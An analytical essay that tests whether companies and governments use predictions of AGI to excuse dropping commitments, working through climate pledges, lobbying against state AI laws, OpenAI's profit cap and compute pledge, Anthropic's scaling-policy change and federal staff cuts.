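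By presenting a choice between betting on AI and constraining it, Schmidt also assumes that the only alternative is to build nothing. A company could instead pay for clean power, and the promised benefits of AI would then justify only the emissions it could not avoid. David Turk, a former deputy energy secretary, told the same hearing that government forecasters expected renewables and storage to make up 93% of the capacity added to American grids in 2025. Elsayed-Ali wants governments to use AI to meet climate targets while adopting policies that reduce its environmental impact.

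Even if the expected benefits of breaking a commitment outweigh the harms, that might not justify breaking it. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a promise gives a person a reason to act and also a reason to disregard some of the considerations that would normally count against acting. If a government recalculates its climate target for each new data centre, the target barely constrains it. Raz's account allows exceptions for emergencies, so someone who wants to break a commitment because of AGI has to show that AGI is an emergency.

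### AI in place of public services

The replacement form has the least support in what people have said. Hanna and Bender cite Gavin Newsom's suggestion that AI could solve California's traffic and homelessness problems, and Demis Hassabis's suggestion that it could help eliminate all diseases within five to ten years. In their account, neither man proposed closing a housing programme or a hospital in the meantime.

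The AI Now Institute comes closer with DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, which Elon Musk led while it cut the federal workforce in 2025. The institute cites an interview in which the journalist Ezra Klein described a general feeling that the government would have to be taken apart and rebuilt for the age of AGI, but Klein was describing other people's views. The institute also suggests that if AGI will make the discoveries Dario Amodei promises, "perhaps there will be no need for federal funding for science at all". It infers this from his predictions and quotes no one proposing such a cut.

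At the April 2025 hearing, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, offered Congress a more concrete plan for an "agentic government", in which AI agents would work under human supervision on tasks such as processing veterans' healthcare paperwork and combating tax fraud. He wanted every agency to start at least one such programme. Wang presented this as help for public employees, so he wasn't arguing for replacing them, though a later government could use his plan to make that argument.

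The order of events would show whether an agency has automated a service or dropped it. A tax office that closes its telephone lines after showing that a chatbot answers just as accurately has automated the service. If it closes them because next year's model is supposed to be good enough, taxpayers lose the service with only a forecast that it will be replaced. The best evidence for this form of the charge would be a budget that cut a service and gave a future AI system as the reason.

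### The race to AGI as a reason against regulation

OpenAI made the exemption argument in its own name in March 2025, in a letter answering the Trump administration's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) wrote that America's AI sector was approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It called for "freedom of intelligence", meaning the freedom to benefit from AGI, and said that autocratic powers and "layers of laws and bureaucracy" both threatened this freedom.

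OpenAI proposed that AI companies voluntarily share information with the federal government and give it access to their models where appropriate. In return, they would get relief from the AI bills that American states were considering, 781 of them so far that year, including protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI argued that state laws could give China an advantage because they are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. It made a similar argument for keeping American developers free to train models on copyrighted material. Fortune (2025) noted how often the proposals mentioned China, and reported OpenAI's suggestion that China would take the lead if the company did not get its way.

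Much of this request falls outside the charge as defined here, because most of the 781 bills were only proposals. But according to a footnote in the letter, an act of Congress could override existing state laws as well as future ones. Copyright law was also in force already, although American courts had not settled whether training a model violates it.

If the race to AGI were reason enough for an exemption, it would also excuse American companies from minimum wages, pollution limits and safety inspections, since these all cost money and a foreign rival may escape them. An advocate of exemption therefore has to show that a particular rule would slow American developers enough to change who gets to AGI first, and that losing the race would do more harm than the rule prevents. OpenAI showed neither for the 781 bills, which dealt with many different subjects.

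Someone can believe in the race and still want rules. Turk told Congress that the stakes were "too high for us to lose", but he wanted to require companies to work with government experts to check that new models would not help terrorists. Wang wanted a single federal standard with "proper guardrails" in place of separate state laws.

OpenAI's argument did not need the word AGI. In a summary posted on its website the same day, OpenAI (2025) made the same requests and used almost the same sentence about freedom, but with "AI as it advances" in place of "AGI". Rivalry with China would have supported those requests just as well without any mention of AGI, which weakens the charge that AGI itself is the excuse.

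Hanna and Bender also say that promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025, but they don't quote a sponsor of the ban giving that reason. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban that July.

### Universal basic compute

In May 2024 Altman wondered on the *All-In* podcast whether the future might look more like "Universal Basic Compute" than universal basic income, a regular payment of money to everyone. According to the transcript in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*, everybody would get a slice of the computing power of GPT-7, a future model. They could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research, and would "own part of the productivity".

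Hanna and Bender mock the idea that a chance to direct a supercomputer could meet a person's needs. Altman's suggestion that people could sell their slices of computing power partly answers this objection, but only if the slices keep their value. In its March 2025 letter, OpenAI estimated that the price of a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold every year. If a slice guaranteed a fixed level of capability and initially sold for $1,000 a month, its monthly price would fall to about $100 after one year and $10 after two. A fixed share of all the computing power might hold its value better, because it would do more each year. Its price would still depend on demand, so the owner could not be sure that selling it would cover the rent.

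Timing is the larger problem. A worker who loses a job to AI needs help that month, but a share of compute would come only after OpenAI or another company had built the model and someone had set up the scheme. If a legislature delayed improving unemployment insurance because it expected universal basic compute, it would be using a claim about AGI to excuse breaking the social contract.

No one has shown that this happened, and Altman did not suggest it. He introduced universal basic compute with "I wonder" and, according to TechSpot, never went into much more detail. He also said that giving people money "might solve some problems". In 2016 he had started a basic income experiment, which paid more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month. In the same interview he said that he would rather put AI tools in people's hands than have a "magic AGI in the sky" shower its inventions on them.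 Universal basic compute is therefore weak evidence of a broken commitment, and a better example of how little detail a promise of compensation can contain.

### What if the claims are true?

People who expect AGI soon can reply that their critics assume the claims about AGI are false. If a technology were about to cure most diseases, or to give one country lasting military dominance, a government that carried on as usual would be failing the public. Obligations made for normal times can reasonably give way in an emergency.

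For example, the British Parliament elected in 1935 should have faced the voters again by 1940, but it postponed the election because of the war. Few commitments matter more than holding elections on time, yet hardly anyone now calls the postponement a breach of the social contract. The emergency was plain to everyone, and Parliament had to pass a new law each year to extend its term by one more year. The election took place in 1945.

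Claims about AGI rarely come with limits like these. Schmidt did not say how many years of extra emissions he would accept before deciding that his bet had failed. OpenAI did not suggest that state rules could return if the company had not built AGI by a certain date. Someone who sincerely believed in the emergency would see little risk in offering such terms, because they would expect to be proved right.

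Even if the claim were true, it would not justify every breach. If AGI arrived next year, developers would still have no reason to break a pledge they could easily keep. Each exception needs its own link to the emergency, just as each data centre needs its own Δp.

### Pretext and cause

A claim can serve as an excuse without anyone meaning it as one. One executive may stop worrying about emissions because they sincerely expect AGI to solve climate change. Another may have already decided to buy cheap gas power and mention AGI because it sounds better than profit. Only the second is using AGI as a pretext, which is what the word "cover" suggests, but the emissions are the same in both cases.

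The remedy depends on whether an executive believes the AGI claim or is using it as a pretext. Evidence that this data centre would have no effect on the chance of a breakthrough might change a sincere executive's mind. An executive using the claim as a pretext would look for another argument if critics defeated it, so only a binding rule would make a difference.

American courts have to detect pretexts in employment discrimination cases. In *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), an aircraft company said it had refused to rehire a Black mechanic because he had taken part in an illegal protest against it. The Supreme Court said he must have a chance to show that this was a pretext, for example with evidence that the company had kept or rehired white employees who had done something comparably serious. A court can check whether an employer applies its stated reason consistently without direct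 evidence of the employer's motive.

One could test AGI claims in a similar way, by checking whether a company drops only the commitments that cost it money and by comparing it with companies that make no such claims. BP, for instance, makes no AGI claims, but it cut its planned spending on renewable energy in February 2025 to improve shareholder returns. If AI companies abandon climate pledges no more often than other companies with growing energy needs, AGI claims probably aren't the cause.

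The test isn't always conclusive. In its March 2025 letter, OpenAI asked for fewer state rules on American developers and a worldwide ban on AI infrastructure aligned with the Chinese Communist Party. These requests look self-interested, but someone who sincerely feared losing a race to China would also make them.

### Calls for more public provision

Several prominent people who expect AGI have asked governments to do more, which weakens the charge. Schmidt (2025), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, told Congress that AGI could bring mass automation, and that policymakers should plan for its effects on workers and create "robust governance structures" without waiting for it to arrive.

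OpenAI went much further in April 2026 with a policy paper on preparing for superintelligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reports that the company proposed a public wealth fund and social programmes that could respond quickly to disruption. The Decoder reports that it also proposed higher capital gains taxes for top earners, corporate taxes on earnings from AI, and trials of a four-day week with no loss of pay. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper* says OpenAI also wanted workers to have portable benefits and data centres to pay their own energy costs. These proposals are hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone who promises AGI wants to abandon the public.

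But a company risks very little by proposing a tax that only a legislature can impose. OpenAI calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" on the page that introduces the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). It offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models, and by June it had received more than 400 responses. Gizmodo is sceptical, and says AI companies had talked for years about needing a new social contract while offering very few ideas for one. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* accepts that readers should suspect self-interest, but finds the paper more comprehensive than anything governments have produced.

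Some of the proposals could also turn into deferred compensation. OpenAI writes that "incremental policy updates won't be enough" as the world moves towards superintelligence. A government could take this as a reason to strengthen unemployment insurance now and build a wealth fund later, or as a reason to skip small reforms. Public support for a new social contract is therefore good evidence against the charge only if the old commitments stay in force until the new ones replace them. The proposal on energy costs is the easiest to check, because a company can start paying those costs at its own data centres before any law requires it.

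### The separate claim that AGI would weaken the social contract

Hanna and Bender object to what people do now in the name of AGI, and their charge could be right even if no one ever builds AGI. Two works from 2025 argue instead that AGI itself would weaken the social contract if it were built.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AGI with oil. Some governments that get most of their money from oil neglect their citizens because they don't depend on a skilled population that pays taxes. Drago and Laine fear that AGI would put many governments and companies in that position, since machines would do the work and people would lose the bargaining power they have from being needed. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes, most of them on wages, supply more than 80% of the US federal government's revenue. If wages collapsed and the government taxed a few AI companies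 instead, it would have less financial reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extend this reasoning to culture and politics as well as the economy. They argue that all three serve human interests partly because they need people to take part. As AI replaces people in one role after another, human influence could shrink until people could not recover it, even if no AI system attempts a takeover.

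These arguments work only if AGI, or something close to it, is possible. Hanna and Bender call AGI a myth, so they could not adopt these arguments without changing their view. People on the two sides may still want much the same policies. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it used the money to support a welfare state and a large public fund. If a society's existing commitments help determine whether sudden wealth reaches its citizens, someone who expects AGI has an especially good reason to keep those commitments.

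## Commitments dropped since 2023 and the reasons given

If institutions use AGI claims to excuse broken commitments, those claims should appear in their reasons for changing course. This can be checked in nine cases where a company or government had accepted an obligation and, since 2023, has withdrawn it, fallen well behind on it or tried to remove it. The table lists each institution's stated reason beside the strongest explanation that does not rely on AGI.

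| Commitment | What changed | Stated reason | AGI or a synonym in the reason? | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: halve emissions and use carbon-free power at all hours by 2030 | Still in force, but emissions are 81% above their 2019 level | AI data centres are growing faster than grids are getting cleaner | No | Customer demand and slow grids |
| Microsoft: remove more carbon than it emits by 2030 (2020); match its power use hour by hour with clean energy (2021) | The first is still in force; Microsoft has reportedly discussed shelving the second | Growth in data centres, and a change in how it counts clean power | No | Cost and shortage of power |
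| Meta: net-zero emissions by 2030 (2020) | Under review | Demand for AI infrastructure outgrew forecasts, and grid connections are slow | Not in the passages quoted in the press | Competition for computing power |
| Google: no AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms (2018) | Google removed it in February 2025 | Countries are competing for leadership in AI | No | Defence contracts |
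| OpenAI: a cap on investors' profits (2019) | OpenAI removed it in October 2025 | It needs more capital, and several companies are pursuing AGI | Yes | Investors' demands |
| OpenAI: 20% of its computing power for alignment (2023) | OpenAI closed the team in May 2024 | None for the missing computing power | No reason given | Products needed the chips |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind (2023) | Anthropic removed it in February 2026 | A pause by one company would leave less careful rivals ahead | Not as the reason | Commercial competition |
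| US states: laws on AI already in force or passed | Congress rejected a ban in July 2025; President Trump issued an order against state laws that December | American dominance in AI, and the cost of conflicting rules | No | Lobbying and party politics |
| US tax service: enough staff to collect taxes | About a quarter of the staff left in early 2025 | Efficiency, with AI to help make up for the losses | AI, but not AGI | A political aim of smaller government |

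### Google's climate targets

Google aims to cut its emissions to half their 2019 level by 2030. It also aims to run on carbon-free electricity at every hour in every region where it operates. ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”* (2026) dates this second goal to 2020. Emissions covered by the first target rose by 18% in 2025. The trade publication ESG Dive reports that they are now 81% above the 2019 level, so Google would have to cut them by about 72% to reach its target, or nearly 23% a year for the next five years.

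Companies sort their emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 covers the fuel a company burns itself, such as diesel in backup generators, scope 2 covers the electricity it buys, and scope 3 covers nearly everything else, including its suppliers' factories. Google's electricity use rose by 37% in 2025, but its combined scope 1 and 2 emissions fell slightly because it bought so much clean power. Its scope 3 emissions, which make up 80% of its total, grew by 25%, mostly because suppliers were making chips and servers and building data centres.

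In *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, Google's chief sustainability officer, Brandt (2026), says the company's AI infrastructure is growing faster than the grid is getting cleaner. She also blames long waits to connect new power plants, supply chain delays, and Asian suppliers whose local grids have little clean power. She does not mention AGI under any name.

Google rejects the social-contract charge in language close to its critics' own. In its environmental report, quoted in Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026), the company promises that AI's growth "doesn't become a rationale for lowering our environmental standards". It has also spent heavily on keeping that promise. In 2025 it signed contracts for a record of more than 12 gigawatts of new clean energy, which suggests that it was not only looking for an excuse.

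But Google has lowered expectations in another way. Brandt calls the targets "moonshots" that were "intentionally aspirational" from the start, and writes that reaching them "is getting harder". If they were only aspirations, Google would break no promise by missing them. However, most people would see a target with a baseline, a percentage and a date as a commitment, and investors or towns near a data centre may have relied on it. Google hasn't withdrawn the targets, so people can still hold it to them in 2030.

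### Microsoft and the change in its accounts

In 2020 Microsoft promised to become "carbon negative" by 2030, which means removing more carbon dioxide from the air than it emits. Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* repeats the promise. But the company's emissions rose 25% in its 2025 financial year, from 16.21 to 20.29 million tonnes, according to ESG Dive.

Part of the increase comes from better accounting. When a wind or solar farm generates a megawatt-hour, its owner receives a certificate that can be sold. An "unbundled" certificate is sold without the electricity, so a company can buy one from a farm that has been running for years and report lower emissions without anyone building anything new. Microsoft paused its use of these certificates, and its reported emissions from electricity then rose from about 0.26 to 2.7 million tonnes. That rise accounts for about 60%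 of the total increase. Without it, Microsoft's emissions would have risen by 10% instead of 25%. Some of the rise was real, because new data centres used more power, but the 25% figure probably overstates the growth in actual pollution.

In the report's foreword, *Responsibly building the AI future* (2026), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief sustainability officer, Melanie Nakagawa, attribute the increase to the expansion of data centres and the pause in certificates. They say Microsoft is not "lowering our ambition", and they don't mention AGI. Nakagawa was more guarded in an interview reported in Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026). She did not directly confirm that the company was on track for 2030, and said that many climate solutions were not growing fast enough to keep pace with AI.

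She has reason to be cautious. In 2025 Microsoft signed up 29 new carbon removal projects, which it expects to take out more than 45 million tonnes over three decades. That averages about 1.5 million tonnes a year, compared with annual emissions of 20.29 million. Contracts from earlier years will remove more, but Microsoft will also have to cut its emissions a great deal.

Microsoft's 2021 target of matching its electricity use with renewable energy in every hour by 2030 is less famous but in more immediate trouble. This is harder than matching its annual use, which the company already does. If a data centre uses 100 megawatt-hours by day and 100 by night, and its owner buys 200 megawatt-hours of solar power, the owner has matched 100% of the annual use but only 50% of the hourly use, and a gas plant may still be running all night.

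Bloomberg's *Microsoft in Talks to Ax Energy Pledge Amid Data Center Boom* (2026) reported in May that Microsoft was considering whether to delay or abandon the hourly target. The story's unnamed sources said the company had made no final decision. A longer version in The Straits Times, *Microsoft in talks to shelve 2030 clean energy target*, adds that a spokesperson spoke of keeping the annual goal but would not comment on the hourly one.

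The same sources said AI costs had tightened budgets across the company, including for the divisions that work on its carbon footprint. Alexia Kelly, who works on carbon policy at the High Tide Foundation, told the newspaper that AI was "an existential fight for survival for Big Tech". By survival she meant competition for business, and a company in that position might cut climate spending whether or not it believed in AGI.

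### Meta's review of its deadline

Meta has gone further than Google or Microsoft by "re-evaluating" its 2020 goal of reaching net-zero emissions by 2030. Its emissions rose by 45% in 2025 to 11.8 million tonnes. According to Scripps News' *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar* (2026), the review also covers Meta's interim targets. The company has not said what changes it is considering or when it will decide.

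Two Meta executives, Rachel Peterson and Blair Swedeen, wrote that the company had expected steady growth and falling clean energy costs when it set the goal. Demand for AI infrastructure then grew faster than almost anyone had predicted, while new power projects waited years for a grid connection. Meta has contracts for more than 30 gigawatts of clean and renewable power, but only about 12 gigawatts are producing electricity so far. Meta may use natural gas when utilities can't supply enough power in time, and several gas projects are under way.

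In the passages Scripps News quotes, the executives describe a forecast that proved wrong. They do not mention superintelligence, although Mark Zuckerberg has made it Meta's goal. An incorrect forecast reasonably explains a delay, but it is a weaker explanation for a promise with no new date, since a company that had underestimated demand could still publish a later deadline and a plan for meeting it.

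Amazon faces less immediate pressure because its deadline for becoming carbon neutral is 2040. Its emissions rose by more than 16% last year and are 58% above their 2019 level, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI race weakens climate pledges at Google, Amazon*. Emissions at both Amazon and Google are now growing faster than sales, which weakens the argument that the companies are polluting more only because they are selling more. However, building a data centre produces emissions years before the centre earns most of its revenue.

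### Is AGI behind the emissions?

None of these companies argues, as Eric Schmidt did, that the world should accept more emissions now because AI will remove them later. Brandt comes closest when she estimates that nine Google products helped other people avoid 41 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, about three times Google's own total. Her claim is easier to check than a prediction about future technology because the savings have supposedly already happened.

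But these savings are a poor justification for the new data centres, because most of the nine products would presumably have saved about as much if Google had built none in 2025. The products include thermostats that learn a household's habits, a tool for planning solar panels, and driving directions that save fuel.

Critics can reply that they would not expect to find AGI mentioned in an environmental report. Sustainability staff write these reports and lawyers check them, while other executives decide how many data centres to build. If those executives are building partly because they expect AGI, the promise of AGI leads to investment in data centres, which leads to a missed target, without anyone having to use AGI as an excuse.

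This is a plausible account of part of the increase, particularly at a company that names superintelligence as its goal. But it claims that the pursuit of AGI caused the increase rather than excused it, and the evidence for that would have to come from elsewhere. Testing the claim would require knowing how much of the new capacity serves paying customers today and how much the company would not have built without the hope of AGI, which the companies do not publish. Microsoft and Amazon rent computing power to thousands of businesses, so ordinary demand could explain much of their growth.

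### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google's promise on weapons is a clearer case, because the company deleted it. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google responded with AI principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

Google removed the list in February 2025. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI as geopolitics grew more complicated. They believed democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with the same values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other aims. The new principles still commit Google to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human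 rights, but they don't rule out any category of weapon.

This is an exemption argument, in which a rule should give way because there is a race to win. But the race in this passage is for leadership in AI, and the argument would apply equally well to a technology that nobody expected to become general. People have made similar arguments about drones and encryption.

Competition for defence work is at least as good an explanation. OpenAI had removed its own ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta had opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and contractors that November. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

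Hassabis's part in the change makes this case harder to judge. He has believed in AGI for longer than almost anyone in the industry, and when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, he reportedly made it a condition that the military not use its technology. A critic could argue that he gave this up because he thought AGI was close and wanted democracies to have it first. If so, AGI was a sincere reason for dropping the pledge, not a pretext. But he might also have changed his mind after Russia invaded Ukraine, as many Europeans did about defence companies.

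### OpenAI's profit cap

Of the nine institutions, only OpenAI used the word AGI in its stated reason for dropping a commitment. Its 2019 cap on returns limited the first investors to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above investors' limits was to go to the nonprofit. The restructuring of October 2025 replaced the capped shares with ordinary ones, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%.

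Sam Altman explained the change in a May 2025 letter to employees, writing that the cap made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with "many great AGI companies". OpenAI had given a plainer reason in December 2024, when it said that it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors at this scale wanted conventional shares.

The two arrangements are easy to compare. Suppose the investors' limits add up to C, and the company eventually distributes a total of T. If T is larger than C, the nonprofit would have received T − C under the old rules. Under the new ones it receives 0.26T, ignoring any later changes in its stake. The two amounts are equal when

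T = C / 0.74

| Total distributed, if C is $300 billion | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $0 | $78 billion |
| $405 billion | $105 billion | $105 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1,700 billion | $520 billion |

The figure for C is invented, but the pattern does not depend on it. The new rules leave the public better off if OpenAI is merely very successful, but much worse off if it earns the enormous sums that people associate with AGI, the outcome OpenAI says it is working towards.

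Investors' objections to the profit cap also cast doubt on Altman's reason for removing it. If competition between several AGI companies will keep any one of them from making extraordinary profits, the cap would seldom have any effect, and investors would have had little reason to object to it. Yet SoftBank could have reduced its investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025, so investors apparently thought the profits might be extraordinary.

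This case gives the social-contract charge some support, because a company dropped a promise to the public and gave an unconvincing explanation based on AGI. But Altman's argument was about competition, and he did not claim that AGI would make up for the loss. The company's need for money is also enough to explain the decision.

### The 20% pledge and the pause

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date. Because that amount was fixed, the team's share would fall to 2% if OpenAI's computing power increased tenfold.

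Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had never given the team the promised share of computing power and had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. By then the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had closed the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". OpenAI said it would spread the work across its other research groups, but it gave no public reason for the shortfall.

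This case is evidence against the charge. OpenAI made the promise because it expected superintelligence and, if Leike is right, broke it because it had ordinary products to sell. Someone who took the company's predictions seriously would have wanted it to keep the promise.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the world could end up less safe. It also said that governments had been slow to act and that a single company could not provide some of the safeguards needed against the most serious dangers. Anthropic still publishes safety plans and assessments of the risks from its models.

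The reasoning is sound only if Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it. Every competing company can believe this about itself, and if they all act on that belief, none of them will pause. Anthropic also knew about competition when it made the pledge in 2023. A critic could fairly say that a promise to stop is useful only when a company has a lot to lose by stopping, and that Anthropic withdrew its promise as it came to have more to lose.

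However, it would be odd to say that Anthropic used AGI as an excuse to avoid an obligation to the public. Anthropic made the pledge only because it expected dangerous AI, and it withdrew the pledge for a reason that would apply to any dangerous technology with several competing developers. Companies that want to sell more of their current models would make the same decision.

### State laws on AI

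Attempts to stop American states from regulating AI continued after the Senate removed the ten-year ban from a budget bill in July 2025. That autumn, supporters tried and failed to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed officials in the order to look for ways to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome.

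An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the states' rules stay in force unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. But the order threatens existing commitments as well as proposed ones. It criticised a 2024 Colorado law that requires companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems in decisions about jobs, loans and housing.

The order's stated aim is American dominance in AI, and its stated objection to state laws is that companies would have to follow fifty different sets of rules. Neither reason depends on AGI. Businesses have complained about conflicting state laws on privacy, car emissions and food labels for decades, and many of the politicians who want to limit state AI laws also oppose regulation in other industries. But the race with China matters more in this argument than it would in one about food labels, because it turns a complaint about paperwork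 into one about national security.

### AI in place of public employees

The cuts at the IRS, the American tax agency, are the closest match to the replacement form of the excuse, in which officials justify shrinking a public service by saying that AI will do its work. The agency lost about a quarter of its staff between January and May 2025 through dismissals and resignation offers. That May, a member of Congress asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent how the agency would collect taxes with fewer people. He answered that better information technology and the "AI boom" would improve collections.

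The staff started leaving before anyone had shown that AI could do their jobs, as one would expect if the charge is right. But Bessent's forecast was about AI, not AGI, and it seems to have come after the decision. The administration was cutting staff across the government, including in agencies where nobody suggested that AI would take over the work, so it would probably have cut the tax service anyway.

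In March 2025 the British government set itself a better rule when Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said that civil servants should not spend time on a task if AI could do it better, faster and to the same standard. That month his finance minister, Rachel Reeves, expected about 10,000 civil service jobs to go, partly because of new technology. But setting a target for job cuts before testing the software gives managers a reason to accept worse results.

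### Similar retreats without AGI

Many companies that never mention AGI have weakened their promises in the same period. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members had promised to bring their lending into line with net-zero emissions by 2050. The banks left shortly before Donald Trump took office and after Republican state officials had threatened financial companies over their climate policies. Several European banks followed, and the alliance closed in October 2025. The oil company Shell had already weakened its 2030 climate target in March 2024.

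Air New Zealand, a closer comparison with Meta, dropped its 2030 emissions target in July 2024 because it could not get enough efficient new aircraft or affordable low-carbon fuel. Like Meta, it said that it had relied on changes in the wider system that came too slowly. It wasn't building data centres, so a company can drop a target for this reason without AI being involved.

These examples show that voluntary commitments in general fared badly after 2023. Politicians turned against climate targets, higher interest rates had made long-term projects more expensive, and companies could see that they would miss their 2030 targets as the date approached. The charge that AGI is an excuse for dropping commitments depends on whether technology companies retreated further than other companies with similar growth in energy use.

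The comparison can't settle this, because no bank or airline has increased its electricity use by more than a third in one year. Apple may be a more useful comparison. It is a technology company of similar size, but it has made few claims about AGI and spent much less on data centres. In April 2025 it said its emissions were more than 60% below their 2015 level. This suggests that building data centres matters more than being in the technology industry. But it doesn't separate the effect of building data centres from the effect of talking about AGI, because most companies that do one also do the other.

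### Obligations that companies and states have added

Expectations of very capable AI have also produced new obligations. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It requires the largest developers to publish plans for preventing severe harm and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, and the state can fine those that don't. Illinois's SB 315 is also aimed at developers of advanced AI. In September 2026, AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their organisations, and several signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

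These additions are evidence against a strong version of the charge, that talk of AGI only ever removes obligations. Without such talk, lawmakers would have had little reason to write a law about catastrophic risks from AI models.

But some of the new obligations are firmer than others. New York can enforce its law in court. Voluntary accords are not legally enforceable, and a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also end their access. Google's list of forbidden uses and Anthropic's pause were voluntary too, and each company removed its promise in a single update to a document it controlled. The new promises also deal mainly with severe risks from future models, and they don't address climate change or help taxpayers who can't reach the tax service.

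### Counting the cases

Only two of the nine cases support the charge, and only partly. OpenAI named AGI when it removed its profit cap, and the US government relied on a forecast about AI to explain how a smaller tax service would manage. Competition or politics explains the other seven better. Counting every appeal to an AI race as an AGI claim would add Google's weapons pledge, Anthropic's pause and the campaign against state laws, for a total of five. The three climate cases would still not count, because the companies attribute them to existing demand. OpenAI's 20% pledge would not count either.

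The count depends heavily on how people chose the cases. All nine became known because journalists or campaigners noticed a retreat, so the list leaves out promises that companies kept without attracting attention. It also leaves out commitments that an institution never made because it expected AGI to make them unnecessary, and no document would record those.

Even a random sample of nine cases would be too small to show how often institutions use AGI as an excuse. If they did so in one of the nine, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from 0.3% to 48%.

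A better test would start with all the commitments companies made, not only the ones they dropped. Researchers could list every dated public commitment that large companies made in 2020, including companies with no interest in AI, and record in 2030 which commitments were still in place and what reasons the companies gave for dropping the rest. They would have to match companies by growth in energy use, because otherwise the results would mostly reflect how much power data centres need.
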